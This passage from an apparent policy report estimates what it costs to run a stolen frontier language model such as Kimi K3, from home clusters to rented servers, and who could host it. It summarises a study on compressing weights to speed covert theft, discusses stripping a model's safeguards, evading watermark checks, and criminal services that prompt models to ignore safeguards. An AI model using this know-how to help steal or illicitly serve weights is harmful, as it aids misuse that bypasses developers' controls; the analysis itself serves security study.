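| One DGX Spark, using its disk | 4-bit experts | 0.16 | 0.3 | 14,000 |
| MacBook Pro, using its disk | 3-bit experts | 0.33 | 0.47 | 28,000 |
| 768 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 5090s | 2-bit | 4 | 50–70 | 350,000 |
| Four Mac Studios | 817 GB | 14.7 | 238 | 1.3 million |
| 16 DGX Sparks | Original | 11–21 | 610–684 | 1–1.8 million |

K3 always reasons before it answers, and its reasoning tokens count towards these totals. If a hard question takes 10,000 tokens, the MacBook could answer two or three a day and the DDR5 machine about 35. The 100,000-token programming task described earlier would take minutes on GB300s, nearly two hours on the Macs, seven hours on the DDR5 machine and three and a half days on the MacBook.

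These speeds are enough for someone with a few questions and plenty of time, but not for a team of agents. Batching helps less than it does on accelerators. Eight requests running together on the DDR4 server could share a single read of the parts that every token uses, about 111 gigabytes, but together they would need up to 207 gigabytes of experts. The server's limit would rise from 3 tokens a second to about 10, or 1.3 for each agent. In oMLX's test of K2.6 on one Mac, running four requests at once raised total output from 21 tokens a second to 41, so each request ran at about half speed.

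### Slow reading

A model has to process its input before it can start to answer. It can process many input tokens in one pass, reading the weights once for all of them, so its speed depends mainly on computing power rather than memory bandwidth. Accelerators have far more computing power than home machines. In the SGLang developers' test of K3, 16 GB200s processed up to about 31,000 input tokens a second with only a few requests in progress, nearly 50 times as fast as the 16 Sparks.

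Machines that run K3 from disk lose much of the benefit of processing tokens together, because a group of tokens needs many different experts. WASTE's developers found that handling 16 tokens at once cut disk reading per token by a factor of only 2.35. On the single DGX Spark, a prompt of 129 tokens, about 100 words, took six and a half minutes, because the software went through every expert in the model.

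This affects agents most because they read much more than a person types. A programming agent may read whole files, error messages and the output of other programs before it writes a line. With 120,000 tokens of input, the 16 Sparks took 170 seconds to begin answering. At their measured speeds, the four Macs would need over eight minutes, the DDR5 machine about half an hour and the MacBook three days. At the rate in SGLang's test, the GB200s would need about four seconds.

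An agent also calls the model many times, usually resending the earlier text with something new at the end. vLLM saves the model's state at the end of each prompt so that the next step only has to process the new part. Without such a feature, the Sparks would spend well over two hours processing input for an agent that took 50 steps with 120,000 tokens of input each.

K3 took about four hours to build a web application for Ziskind on the Mac cluster. A cloud service did the same job in 15 minutes, but it used other models, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference. On the Spark cluster, ciprianveg at first found K3 too slow for programming with agents, because it wrote only 8.8 tokens a second with 64,000 tokens of earlier text. After improving the software and switching to a newer helper model, ciprianveg measured 13 tokens a second with 60,000 tokens of earlier text and wrote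 that it had "started to be usable". The hardware was the same, so some of the barrier at this level comes from immature software and will shrink as the software improves.

### Files compressed for theft

A thief who copies weights over a network has a reason to compress them, since a longer transfer gives the victim more time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how far a thief could compress a model if the compressed file did not have to run. Normal quantization has to produce a file that a computer can use efficiently. A thief can instead choose a format that takes a lot of time and computation to unpack, and repair the damage from compression after the theft.

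The researchers divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a table of typical values. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To recover the model, they rebuilt the weights from the tables and trained it further on ordinary text and example instructions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters shrank to 1.15 bits per parameter and, after training on a billion tokens, lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Brown and colleagues estimate that compression of this kind could shorten a hidden transfer from months to days.

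They ran the full process only on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. They found signs that larger models compress better, but only by measuring errors in the weights, not by restoring a large model and testing it. The saving would also be smaller for a model like K3, which already uses close to four bits per parameter. At 1.15 bits per parameter, K3 would still take up about 400 gigabytes.

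This method makes a model easier to steal but not easier to run. The restored weights are full size, and repairing them takes more hardware than inference because training has to store both the parameters and corrections to them. A thief could rent that hardware briefly and pass on the repaired copy, but the recipient would need as much memory as the original requires, or would have to quantize the copy in the usual way and accept the loss of quality.

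## What does running a stolen model cost, and does the purpose change the answer?

One copy of Kimi K3 costs about $87 an hour to run on rented accelerators, or $62,500 a month. Someone with a few dozen questions could finish within a day, for about $2,000. A service for ten thousand people would need at least four servers, which would cost $250,000 a month.

### The price of one copy

The smallest standard set-up for K3 is one server with eight B300s. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. At that price, renting eight costs $86.80 an hour, $2,083 a day and about $62,500 for 30 days. The article also gives prices for three other Nvidia chips that can run K3.

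| Chips for one copy of K3 | Price per accelerator-hour | Cost per hour | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | $10.85 | $87 | $62,500 |
| 32 H100s | $2.95 | $94 | $68,000 |
| 16 H200s | $6.88 | $110 | $79,300 |
| 16 B200s | $9.52 | $152 | $109,700 |

Running K3 takes four times as many H100s as B300s, but the H100s cost only slightly more in total. But older chips like the H100 are slower with K3's number format, so each token costs more.

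The B300 price is uncertain because EconoTimes calls it "implied" and does not explain how it was calculated. Other indices cover the B200, for which EconoTimes gives $9.52. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes two lower B200 prices from early December, $8.92 from the index provider Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. If EconoTimes overstates the B300 price by the same proportion, the true price is between about $7.50 and $10.20, and a server costs $60 to $81 an hour.

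Prices from individual sellers vary even more. Cyfuture Cloud's *Rent NVIDIA B300 GPU* (2026) lists $7 to $12 per accelerator-hour for bulk or long-term rentals, and more than $12 for on-demand rentals from the largest cloud companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 to about $11. A firmer figure should soon be available, because S&P Global's price-reporting business, Platts, launched daily prices for the B300 and three other chips on 1 December, according to 吳 (2026), in the Taiwanese report *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. The costs below assume $87 an hour for a B300 server, and would be about 30% lower at the bottom of the range.

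A server with eight B300s costs $300,000 to $500,000 to buy, according to Cyfuture Cloud, which is as much as renting one for five to eight months. The company rents out chips, so it benefits if buying looks expensive, but its price of $53,000 for a single B300 is consistent with that range. The buyer also has to pay for electricity, cooling and space.

A cloud company or government with spare servers could run a stolen model for about a fifth of what a renter pays. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the cost of a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) that owns the chip. At that rate, running one copy of K3 would cost $18 an hour, or $13,000 a month.

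A closed model may need more chips than K3. If Li's central estimate of its size is right, Claude Fable 5 would need 16 to 24 chips with as much memory as the B300, which would cost $125,000 to $187,000 a month. A model with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each would need 56 chips, which would cost $437,000 a month.

### Why one user pays so much per token

A single user pays for the whole server, however few tokens it produces. vLLM measured K3 at 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 GB300s. If GB300s cost the same as B300s, that would come to about $410 per million tokens, compared with the $15 that Moonshot AI charges. On eight GB300s, the speed was 111 tokens a second, so doubling the number of chips made K3 only 6% faster.

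Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware, tested K3 on a single server with eight B300s. Serving one user, it generated 101 tokens a second, which works out to $239 per million tokens, 16 times Moonshot's price. Adding a helper model raised the speed to 188 tokens a second and lowered the cost to $129. vLLM reached 331 tokens a second with a helper model on eight GB300s, but its test used easily predicted text.

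Sharing the server reduces the cost much further. The table shows Openzeka's results without a helper model, with costs based on a rate of $86.80 an hour.

| Requests at once | Tokens/s for each request | Tokens/s in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | $239 |
| 4 | 73 | 293 | $82 |
| 16 | 44 | 703 | $34 |
| 32 | 35 | 1,126 | $21 |
| 64 | 27 | 1,759 | $14 |

With 64 requests at once, the cost falls just below Moonshot's price, even though total output rises more slowly than the number of requests.

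The helper model stops being useful as the server fills up. In Openzeka's test, it made no difference with 16 requests at once, and with 64 it cut total output from 1,759 tokens a second to 717. Checking drafts that K3 then rejects wastes computing time, which matters little with a single user but a lot when other requests are waiting.

Openzeka used questions and answers of only 128 tokens each, and warns that its results are better for comparing set-ups than for predicting real costs. Longer texts are much more expensive to process. The cloud company Lambda tested K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at once, each with 8,192 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. The chips produced a total of 298 output tokens a second, so a million would cost $142. Thunder Compute reports that Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, so Moonshot would charge about $27 for the same work, including the four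 million input tokens.

Large hosts have hardware that can run models at a lower cost per token. In SemiAnalysis's test with programming agents, K3 cost 79% less per token on a GB300 rack, which links 72 chips, than on B300 servers. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip when such a rack is set up for high total output. At the B300's rental price, that works out to about $1.50 per million tokens.

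A host with customers around the world can also keep its chips busy day and night. Someone who rents a server for a month and uses it for two hours a day pays 12 times as much per token as someone who uses it 24 hours a day.

### A short consultation

Suppose someone asks a stolen model 50 questions about something dangerous, and each answer takes 10,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, for a total of 500,000 tokens. A B300 server would generate the answers one after another in 82 minutes, at a cost of about $120. Moonshot would charge $7.50 for the same number of tokens from K3.

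In practice the person would pay for more than 82 minutes, because copying the file, getting the software to work and reading the answers all take time. A full day costs $2,083. Two hours of use a week for six months would cost about $4,500 if the person could rent by the hour. Hourly rental may be difficult to get for the newest chips, because most providers offer the B300 through waiting lists or early-access programmes, according to Cyfuture Cloud.

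Someone willing to wait would not need to rent anything. The home machine described earlier, with 768 gigabytes of memory, could generate 500,000 tokens in a day and a half, and the MacBook could do it in 18 days, although both used compressed versions of K3.

### A month of agent work

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps in 30 days. At each step, it writes 1,000 tokens, receives 2,000 tokens of results from its tools and rereads 100,000 tokens of earlier text. Over the month, it writes 100 million tokens, reads 200 million new ones and rereads 10 billion.

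One B300 server could do this. At 101 tokens a second, writing the output would take eleven and a half days, leaving more than half the month for reading input and waiting for tools. The rent would still be $62,500. The same work would cost about $5,100 at Moonshot's prices: $1,500 for output, $600 for new input and $3,000 for the repeated text, for which Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens, according to GMI Cloud.

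Several agents could share the server. In SemiAnalysis' test with programming agents, each B300 processed a total of 6,083 input and output tokens a second, while each user received 50 tokens a second. At that rate, eight chips would process one agent's 10.3 billion tokens in two and a half days. The server could therefore handle about 12 agents, at $5,200 each, if their mix of new and repeated text was similar to the test's. A thief with enough work for 12 agents could roughly match Moonshot's price, but running only one would cost 12 times as much per agent.

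These costs are based on software that saves its results for earlier text, as vLLM does. Umans runs K3 on two B300 servers and keeps the results for paused agents in about 3 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 24.8 million tokens. A thief would need similar software for the stolen model.

A month's rent would also have paid for the four Mac Studios described earlier, when Apple still sold them. They would take about three months to do one agent's work, even if they never had to reprocess earlier text. For a single agent with no deadline, buying slow machines is cheaper than renting fast ones.

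### A service for many users

If 10,000 people each use a stolen model for 20,000 tokens of output a day, the model generates 6 billion tokens a month, or about 2,300 a second on average. People do not spread their requests evenly, so the host might need capacity for three times the average. At Openzeka's throughput for 64 simultaneous requests, that takes four B300 servers, which together cost $250,000 a month, or $25 per user.

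This estimate is low because it assumes short questions and answers. With texts as long as those in Lambda's test, and no reuse of earlier text, the service would cost about ten times as much. A more efficient set-up would reduce the cost per token but cost more upfront. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends would cost about $500,000 a month at the B300's price.

A legal host could spread these costs over many customers. A host with a stolen model would have to find customers without advertising openly, and until it had enough, much of its hardware would sit idle.

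### Would heavier use of inference make stolen weights less valuable?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that running costs could make stolen weights less valuable over time. The argument assumes that training compute stays at about GPT-4's level while developers improve their models by using a hundred times as much inference per task. This looked plausible in early 2025. Employees of leading AI companies had reportedly seen only modest gains from larger training runs, and OpenAI's new o3 model had used about $3,000 of computing on a single puzzle at its highest setting.

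On these assumptions, theft saves less and less money. A thief avoids the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, but that cost was already falling about fourfold each year as algorithms and chips improved. The thief still has to pay for inference, which is now a hundred times as expensive per task. Ord concludes that running the stolen model as widely as the leading models are used would cost far more than the developer spent on training it.

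Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways of improving a model, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective increase = increase in training + 0.7 × increase in inference

By this rule, a 100-fold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in training compute. A thief who steals the weights gets the benefit of the extra training for free, but has to pay for the extra inference on every task.

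Some people have applied this reasoning to terrorist groups, which might steal a model but would struggle to find the money and hardware to get much output from it. If several states stole the same model, the one with the most chips would benefit most. However, a model that relies on heavy computation at inference can have fewer parameters, which makes its file smaller and easier to steal.

A later version of Ord's paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), published in October by the research organisation GovAI, makes a weaker claim. It says that more inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, but makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. They could afford to use a lot of inference on each task, so a less capable model might be enough, which would make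 more models dangerous in the wrong hands.

Critics of the argument about terrorists go further and say that giving instructions for a weapon, and some help fixing mistakes in the laboratory, takes very little computing. The cost of the short consultation supports this claim, at least for a model of K3's size. The next table shows how the three examples would change if every task needed a hundred times as much inference.

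| Purpose | Tokens written now | Rent now | Rent with 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions | 500,000 | $2,080 | $2,080 to $7,100 |
| One agent for a month | 100 million | $62,500 | $560,000 |
| 10,000 users for a month | 6 billion | $250,000 | $25 million |

The cost of the consultation hardly changes because one person's questions leave most of a server's capacity unused. A hundred times as much inference would be 50 million tokens. If the model worked on all the questions at once, a B300 server would need about eight hours at Openzeka's rate for 64 requests, so a day's rent would still cover it. At the slower rate in Lambda's test, the work would take two days on 16 B200s and cost $7,100. A small group, or one person with savings, could afford either amount.

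The agent's cost rises about ninefold, because the first server had room for 12 agents and the work now fills nine servers. The service has little spare capacity, so its cost rises the full hundredfold. Ord's argument therefore applies well to large services and large numbers of agents, but hardly at all to someone with a few questions. Whether it applies to terrorists depends on whether their plan needs information or a large amount of work by agents.

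Training costs also help show the scale at which Ord's argument applies. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, enough to run one copy of K3 for 104 years, or about a hundred copies for one year. A thief who ran a few copies would therefore spend far less on inference than a developer spends on training. But if each task took a hundred times as much inference, the thief would need a hundred copies to do the work of one, and running them for a year would cost about as much as training GPT-4.

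### Did training stop growing?

Ord's assumption about inference has held up better than the one about training. Models now write long chains of reasoning, and vLLM warns that low scores in K3 tests come more often from answers being cut off than from wrong answers.

The computation needed for training has grown as well. Thunder Compute's comparison of Kimi models shows that K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.6, and just over three times as many active ones. Training computation per token is roughly proportional to active parameters, so K3 needed about three times as much per token. The evidence for closed models is weaker. Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no growth. Ord's second paper moved the assumed plateau from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's.

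If training and inference both keep growing, stealing a model saves more money than Ord's first paper assumed, but running it also costs the thief more. The purpose then matters even more, because a thief who wants to ask only a few questions gets a model that cost far more to train and pays only a little more to run it.

Developers can also use inference to improve the weights themselves, a possibility that both of Ord's papers discuss. A developer lets a model reason at length about many problems, then trains a new model to give the resulting answers more directly. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. It searched slowly through possible moves to find better ones, trained its network to predict them without the search, and repeated the process. The developer of such a model has already paid for much of the inference, so a thief who takes the weights gets the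 benefit without paying for it.

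## Who can run the largest models, and can one host serve everyone else?

Few people could run a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 themselves, but one host with a few servers could let thousands of others use it over the internet. The need for accelerators therefore limits the number of hosts much more than the number of users. An illicit host would also have to find customers and avoid being shut down, which may be harder than getting the hardware.

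### Leaks of smaller models

Private AI models have leaked before. In the three best-known cases, people were running the model at home within days or weeks.

| Model | Leaked | Parameters | Hardware that could run it | Time until home use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | About 1 billion | Graphics card with 4 GB of memory | The same month |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Laptop, for the smaller versions | About a week |
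| Mistral's Miqu | January 2024 | 70 billion | Laptop with 64 GB of memory | Days |

NovelAI charged $10 to $25 a month for access to a model that drew anime-style pictures. Hackers attacked its server on 6 October 2022, three days after the picture service opened, and released the model and its training code (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*). NovelAI had built the model on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public image model, according to the notes to the company's own later release of the weights. Anyone with a modest graphics card could therefore use the leaked copy for free.

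Tutorials for the leaked model spread quickly on Chinese social media. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where people commission artists, by comparing orders for anime character drawings with orders for wallpapers, which the model was unlikely to draw well. Their results imply that the average price of the drawings fell by about 47% and the number of orders more than tripled. (They report a 64% fall and a 121% rise, but they reached those figures by treating differences in logarithms as percentages.) Comparing only two kinds of picture gives weak evidence that the leak caused these changes, but changes this large are consistent with many people using the model soon after it leaked.

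LLaMA was a family of four language models. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and a copy appeared on the forum 4chan a week later, according to the news report *Runaway LLaMA*. Users put more copies on other sites, and Meta responded with takedown requests.

On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which shrank LLaMA's parameters to four bits each so that a MacBook could run the smaller versions. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 7-billion-parameter version (4 gigabytes) that night and the 13-billion-parameter version (just under 8 gigabytes) the next morning. By 13 March, other people had the smallest version working on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a phone at 26. The strongest version, with 65 billion parameters, needed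 more powerful hardware, and one user ran it on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that cost at least $8,000.

A user posted Miqu, a model developed by the French company Mistral, on Hugging Face, and an anonymous post on 4chan linked to the files the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Users had already tested it by then, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Mistral apparently did not try to have the files removed.

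The download page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, lists three compressed versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, all in the format that llama.cpp uses. Some people already owned a computer that could run them. Willison (2024), in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, ran a different 70-billion-parameter model on a 64-gigabyte MacBook Pro bought a year before Miqu leaked. Siml, in *Running a 70 Billion-Parameter LLM on Your Laptop?*, used an older Mac to run a two-bit version of Llama 2, the model Mistral had based Miqu on.

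These cases are weak evidence of how many people could use a stolen model the size of K3, whose 1.5-terabyte file is 32 times as large as the largest version of Miqu and about 200 times as large as the bigger LLaMA file on Willison's laptop. People could run the leaked models on machines they already had, so curiosity was reason enough to try them. The designs were also public, because NovelAI and Mistral had started from published models and Meta had described LLaMA in a paper. Programmers could therefore adapt existing software or write new software within days.

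The leaks are better evidence of how weights spread. Once copies were on several sites, Meta had no practical way to recall them.

### How people use open-weight models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models. Small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about 75% of downloads. The report also lists the ten most popular models in each size class as of May 2026. The last column below gives the total downloads of the ten models in each class.

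| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 299 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 844 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 650 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 276 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 87 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 78 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 119 million |

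Models with more than 250 billion parameters received about 5% of these downloads, or 119 million, which is far more than the number of people with the hardware to run them. The count includes every request to Hugging Face for a model's files, so automated tests and repeated requests inflate it. Kimi K2.5, for example, had 11.7 million downloads, which would total almost 7 billion gigabytes if each were a full copy of about 590 gigabytes. The count can also understate how many people use a model, because a host may download it once and then serve it to thousands of people.

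*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, counting at most one download per user per day, and found that groups which compress and repackage other developers' models had become a major part of the open-model ecosystem. One such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. It prepares models for a program that runs them on home computers. So running models at home is common, but people mostly do it with models small enough for their computers.

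People use the largest models mainly through hosts. Some of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a website that passes users' requests to many hosts. In June 2025, two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models together handled up to 75.6% of the tokens that OpenRouter's users sent to leading open models, according to Lambert and Brand. Xiaomi released a 309-billion-parameter model in December 2025 and by January had 27.2% of the tokens, without a matching number of downloads. DeepSeek had another 31.1%, so these two developers of very large models had more than half of the hosted use.

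OpenRouter's users may not be typical. Longpre and colleagues rejected its data as a general measure because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users and attracts people who want models unavailable elsewhere. Lambert and Brand's figures also covered only each month's top ten models.

The size of the hosts is stronger evidence. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks AI, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. The home cluster of 16 DGX Sparks described earlier would need over 1,800 years to read one day's worth of those tokens with K3. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Fireworks also serves smaller models and reuses earlier results for some of the text. But even a few thousand home clusters would add little to the total.

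### The hosts of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. OpenRouter offered the model from seven hosts that day, most of them at Moonshot's own prices (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Fireworks AI, an early host, announced in *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* that customers could also train the model further from the first day. Together AI (2026) announced on 29 July that K3 was live on its servers, as part of a partnership covering all of Moonshot's future open models.

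A day later, Microsoft's cloud customers could use K3 as well. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains that Fireworks runs the model while Microsoft handles identity, billing and purchasing, so the customer needs no accelerators. DeepInfra, another host, later counted more than 15 companies offering K3 on OpenRouter. Competition has since lowered the price. Some hosts on OpenRouter's K3 page, *MoonshotAI*, charge around $10 per million output tokens, a third less than Moonshot.

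Willison notes that K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot can enforce that against a registered company with assets to lose, but a criminal host would already be breaking the law and would have little reason to respect a licence.

### One host for thousands of users

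If 10,000 people each ran their own copy of K3, they would need 80,000 B300s. A host serving all of them, as in the earlier example, would need about 32 for short texts or 320 for long ones. The host pays for the accelerators and solves the technical problems once, and its users need only an internet connection and a way to pay.

Someone with no accelerators could still use a stolen model if at least one capable operator were willing to serve the public. This weakens the argument that hardware requirements would keep most people from using the model. Model size also matters less for a host than for home users, since a host that needed three times as many chips could divide the cost among its customers.

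The authorities could also shut down a host, and everyone who relied on it would lose access at once. Thousands of people had DeCSS on their own computers, so no court could remove every copy. An illicit AI service would have some way of collecting money, and either servers in a particular building or an account with a cloud company. Police could seize the servers, or the cloud company could end the rental. The operator might keep a copy of the weights and start again, but would need another set of accelerators.

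A criminal group or an intelligence agency could instead host a model only for its own members, without advertising. One B300 server can handle about 100 requests at once, enough for an organisation with several hundred members who use the model occasionally. The organisation would give up the income from customers but avoid most of the risks of running a public service.

### What would limit an illicit host?

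In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money from a public service. Banerjee thinks even a state such as Russia has too few GPUs to match the prices of a company like OpenAI, which spreads its costs over far more customers.

K3's costs suggest that an illicit host would struggle to undercut legal services for ordinary customers. Even a rented server that is kept busy can only just match Moonshot's price per token, and some other legal hosts charge less. The illicit host would also have to pay for idle time and replace any servers it lost. Few people would choose it over a legal service of the same quality at the same price.

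Price matters much less to people who want something legal companies refuse to provide. A thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as Banerjee notes, and then sell help with fraud, hacking or weapons. The service for 10,000 people described earlier would cost about $25 per user per month, the same as NovelAI's most expensive subscription. An illicit host could charge these customers several times that amount and make a profit.

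Banerjee makes an exception for a stolen model that the developer has not yet released, since customers could not get it anywhere else. The developer would probably respond by releasing the model and undercutting the thief, although Banerjee concedes that corporate bureaucracy might delay this. A bigger problem is that developers hold back some models because they are dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic was limiting Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies so that they could improve their defences before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). A developer in that position could not release the model to compete with a thief without causing some of the harm it was trying to prevent, so competition from the developer is least likely to stop an illicit host from offering the most dangerous models.

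Open-weight models would eventually take away many of the host's customers. Cloutier and colleagues compared open and closed models on benchmarks and found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 4.8 and six months, respectively. An illicit host might therefore have about half a year before a free model scored as well as the stolen one. The stolen model's advantage could last longer, because benchmarks miss some differences between models. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in the same comparison, yet Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work.

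A public service would also risk exposing the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any service it suspected. Developers already mark some models. For example, Mensch described the leaked copy of Miqu as watermarked, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

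Such a test could prove that a service was using the stolen model, but not who was running it or where. The developer would also need access to the service, which would be difficult to get if the host accepted only customers it knew. The risk that the model will be recognized therefore deters a government more than it deters an anonymous criminal group. Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to publish stolen weights or offer them as a service, because exposure would do it serious diplomatic harm.

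A thief could avoid the problems of hosting by selling the weights. Banerjee imagines other states paying $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights would be worth that much when open models are only months behind. Buyers would have to supply the hardware, so the most likely ones would be governments and companies that already have plenty of it. They might then host the model themselves, at least for their own staff.

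### Criminal AI services and stolen accounts

Criminals already sell access to AI models, but the known services have mostly avoided the cost of running a large one. WormGPT, which appeared on criminal forums in 2023, was reportedly a version of GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion parameters. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found that one later service with the same name relied on xAI's Grok and another on Mistral's Mixtral, with added instructions to ignore the models' safeguards.

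These sellers apparently found it easier to misuse an existing model than to host a powerful one of their own. This is only weak evidence about what they would do with a stolen frontier model, because they have never had one to sell. A model that was clearly better than anything available legally might justify a much larger investment.

Other criminals steal access to hosted models. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach AI models at the account owner's expense, apparently to resell the access. It estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. Later that year, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using customers' stolen keys to get into its AI service and selling the access to others.

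Restricted models can be misused in the same way. People without permission got access to Mythos in April 2026, soon after Anthropic began sharing it. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

Someone who steals access to a model needs no accelerators, because the model is already running on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. But the company can block the account, and it may keep records of what the intruder asked. Someone who steals the weights has to find hardware to run them, but the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy. For a person with only a few questions, stealing access would usually be easier.

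Hijacked cloud accounts could also supply the accelerators to run stolen weights. Criminals have used them for years to mine cryptocurrency, which also takes a lot of computing power. Sysdig's figure of $46,000 a day would rent 22 B300 servers, so a large customer's account could in principle support a sizeable service. However, few accounts have immediate access to that many of the newest chips, and the owner would probably stop the rental after noticing the bill. Hijacked accounts therefore seem better suited to a few hours or days of private use than to a service with paying customers.

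### Who has enough accelerators?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Roughly 16 million H100 equivalents were probably in operation, and the rest were awaiting installation. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for five companies, along with each estimate divided by 32, the number of H100s one copy of K3 needs.

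| Owner or user | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Copies of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| World (all chips sold) | 20 million | 625,000 |
| Google (owned) | 5 million | 156,000 |
| Meta (owned) | 2.3 million | 72,000 |
| OpenAI (used) | 1.7 million | 53,000 |
| Anthropic (used) | Over 1 million | Over 31,000 |
| xAI (used) | 600,000–700,000 | 19,000–22,000 |

The numbers of copies are rough estimates because H100 equivalents measure computing speed rather than memory, and because Google's and Amazon's chips would need their own software. No company would use all its chips for one model. The totals are also a year old, and Epoch AI expected the world's computing power to roughly triple in 2026.

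Epoch AI estimates that the five largest AI developers together used less than half of the world's operating capacity. That left more than 8 million H100 equivalents with others, such as cloud companies, smaller AI developers and firms that use AI to recommend videos or products. One ten-thousandth of that would be enough to run 25 copies of K3. The overall supply of chips is therefore no obstacle to running one copy, although a particular thief may struggle to get the chips.

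Running a model as widely as its developer does costs far more than running one copy. At the B300's current rental price, one copy of K3 would cost about $760,000 a year. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to media reports, which would rent enough servers to run about 21,000 copies for a year. That spending includes research and training, so a thief could serve as many people for less, but even a tenth of it would be $1.6 billion.

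The largest technology companies have enough hardware to run a stolen model at the same scale as its developer, and the engineers to adapt it to their chips. The risk of lawsuits, prosecution and lost customers deters them, and these would be very hard to avoid if thousands of employees worked on a stolen product. An internal copy would be easier to hide than a public service.

Governments vary more. The United States and China have large AI industries and could order or persuade companies to provide accelerators. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. A government without such an industry could buy 100 B300 servers for $30 million to $50 million, if the seller's country allowed the export. Those servers could run 100 copies of K3, or about 1,200 of the agents described earlier, which would be useful for hacking or intelligence work. Enough servers to run 53,000 copies, OpenAI's figure in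 the table, would cost $16 billion to $27 billion before electricity and buildings. Only a few governments could spend that much, and fewer could get the chips.

Small firms can run a few copies, as Umans does, and thousands of companies could afford to rent two B300 servers for about $125,000 a month. Few of them would have a reason to risk prosecution for using a stolen model when they can use K3 legally.

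Criminal groups have more reason to take the risk, but rarely own data-centre hardware. The most successful ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, earn millions of dollars a year and could afford to run one or several copies of the model. They would have trouble getting the machines, because they would have to either deal with a cloud company to rent them or find a dealer, a building and enough electricity to buy and run their own. A small gang that makes a few thousand dollars a month could rent the hardware for a day or two, but would otherwise need to use a copy hosted by someone else.

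Most individuals don't own hardware that can run a model of this size at a useful speed. Wealthy enthusiasts with linked desktop computers do, and people with some savings could rent a server for a day if they found a cloud company willing to rent them one. Everyone else would have to wait seconds for each token or find a host.

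## Is hardware getting cheap enough to remove the barrier?

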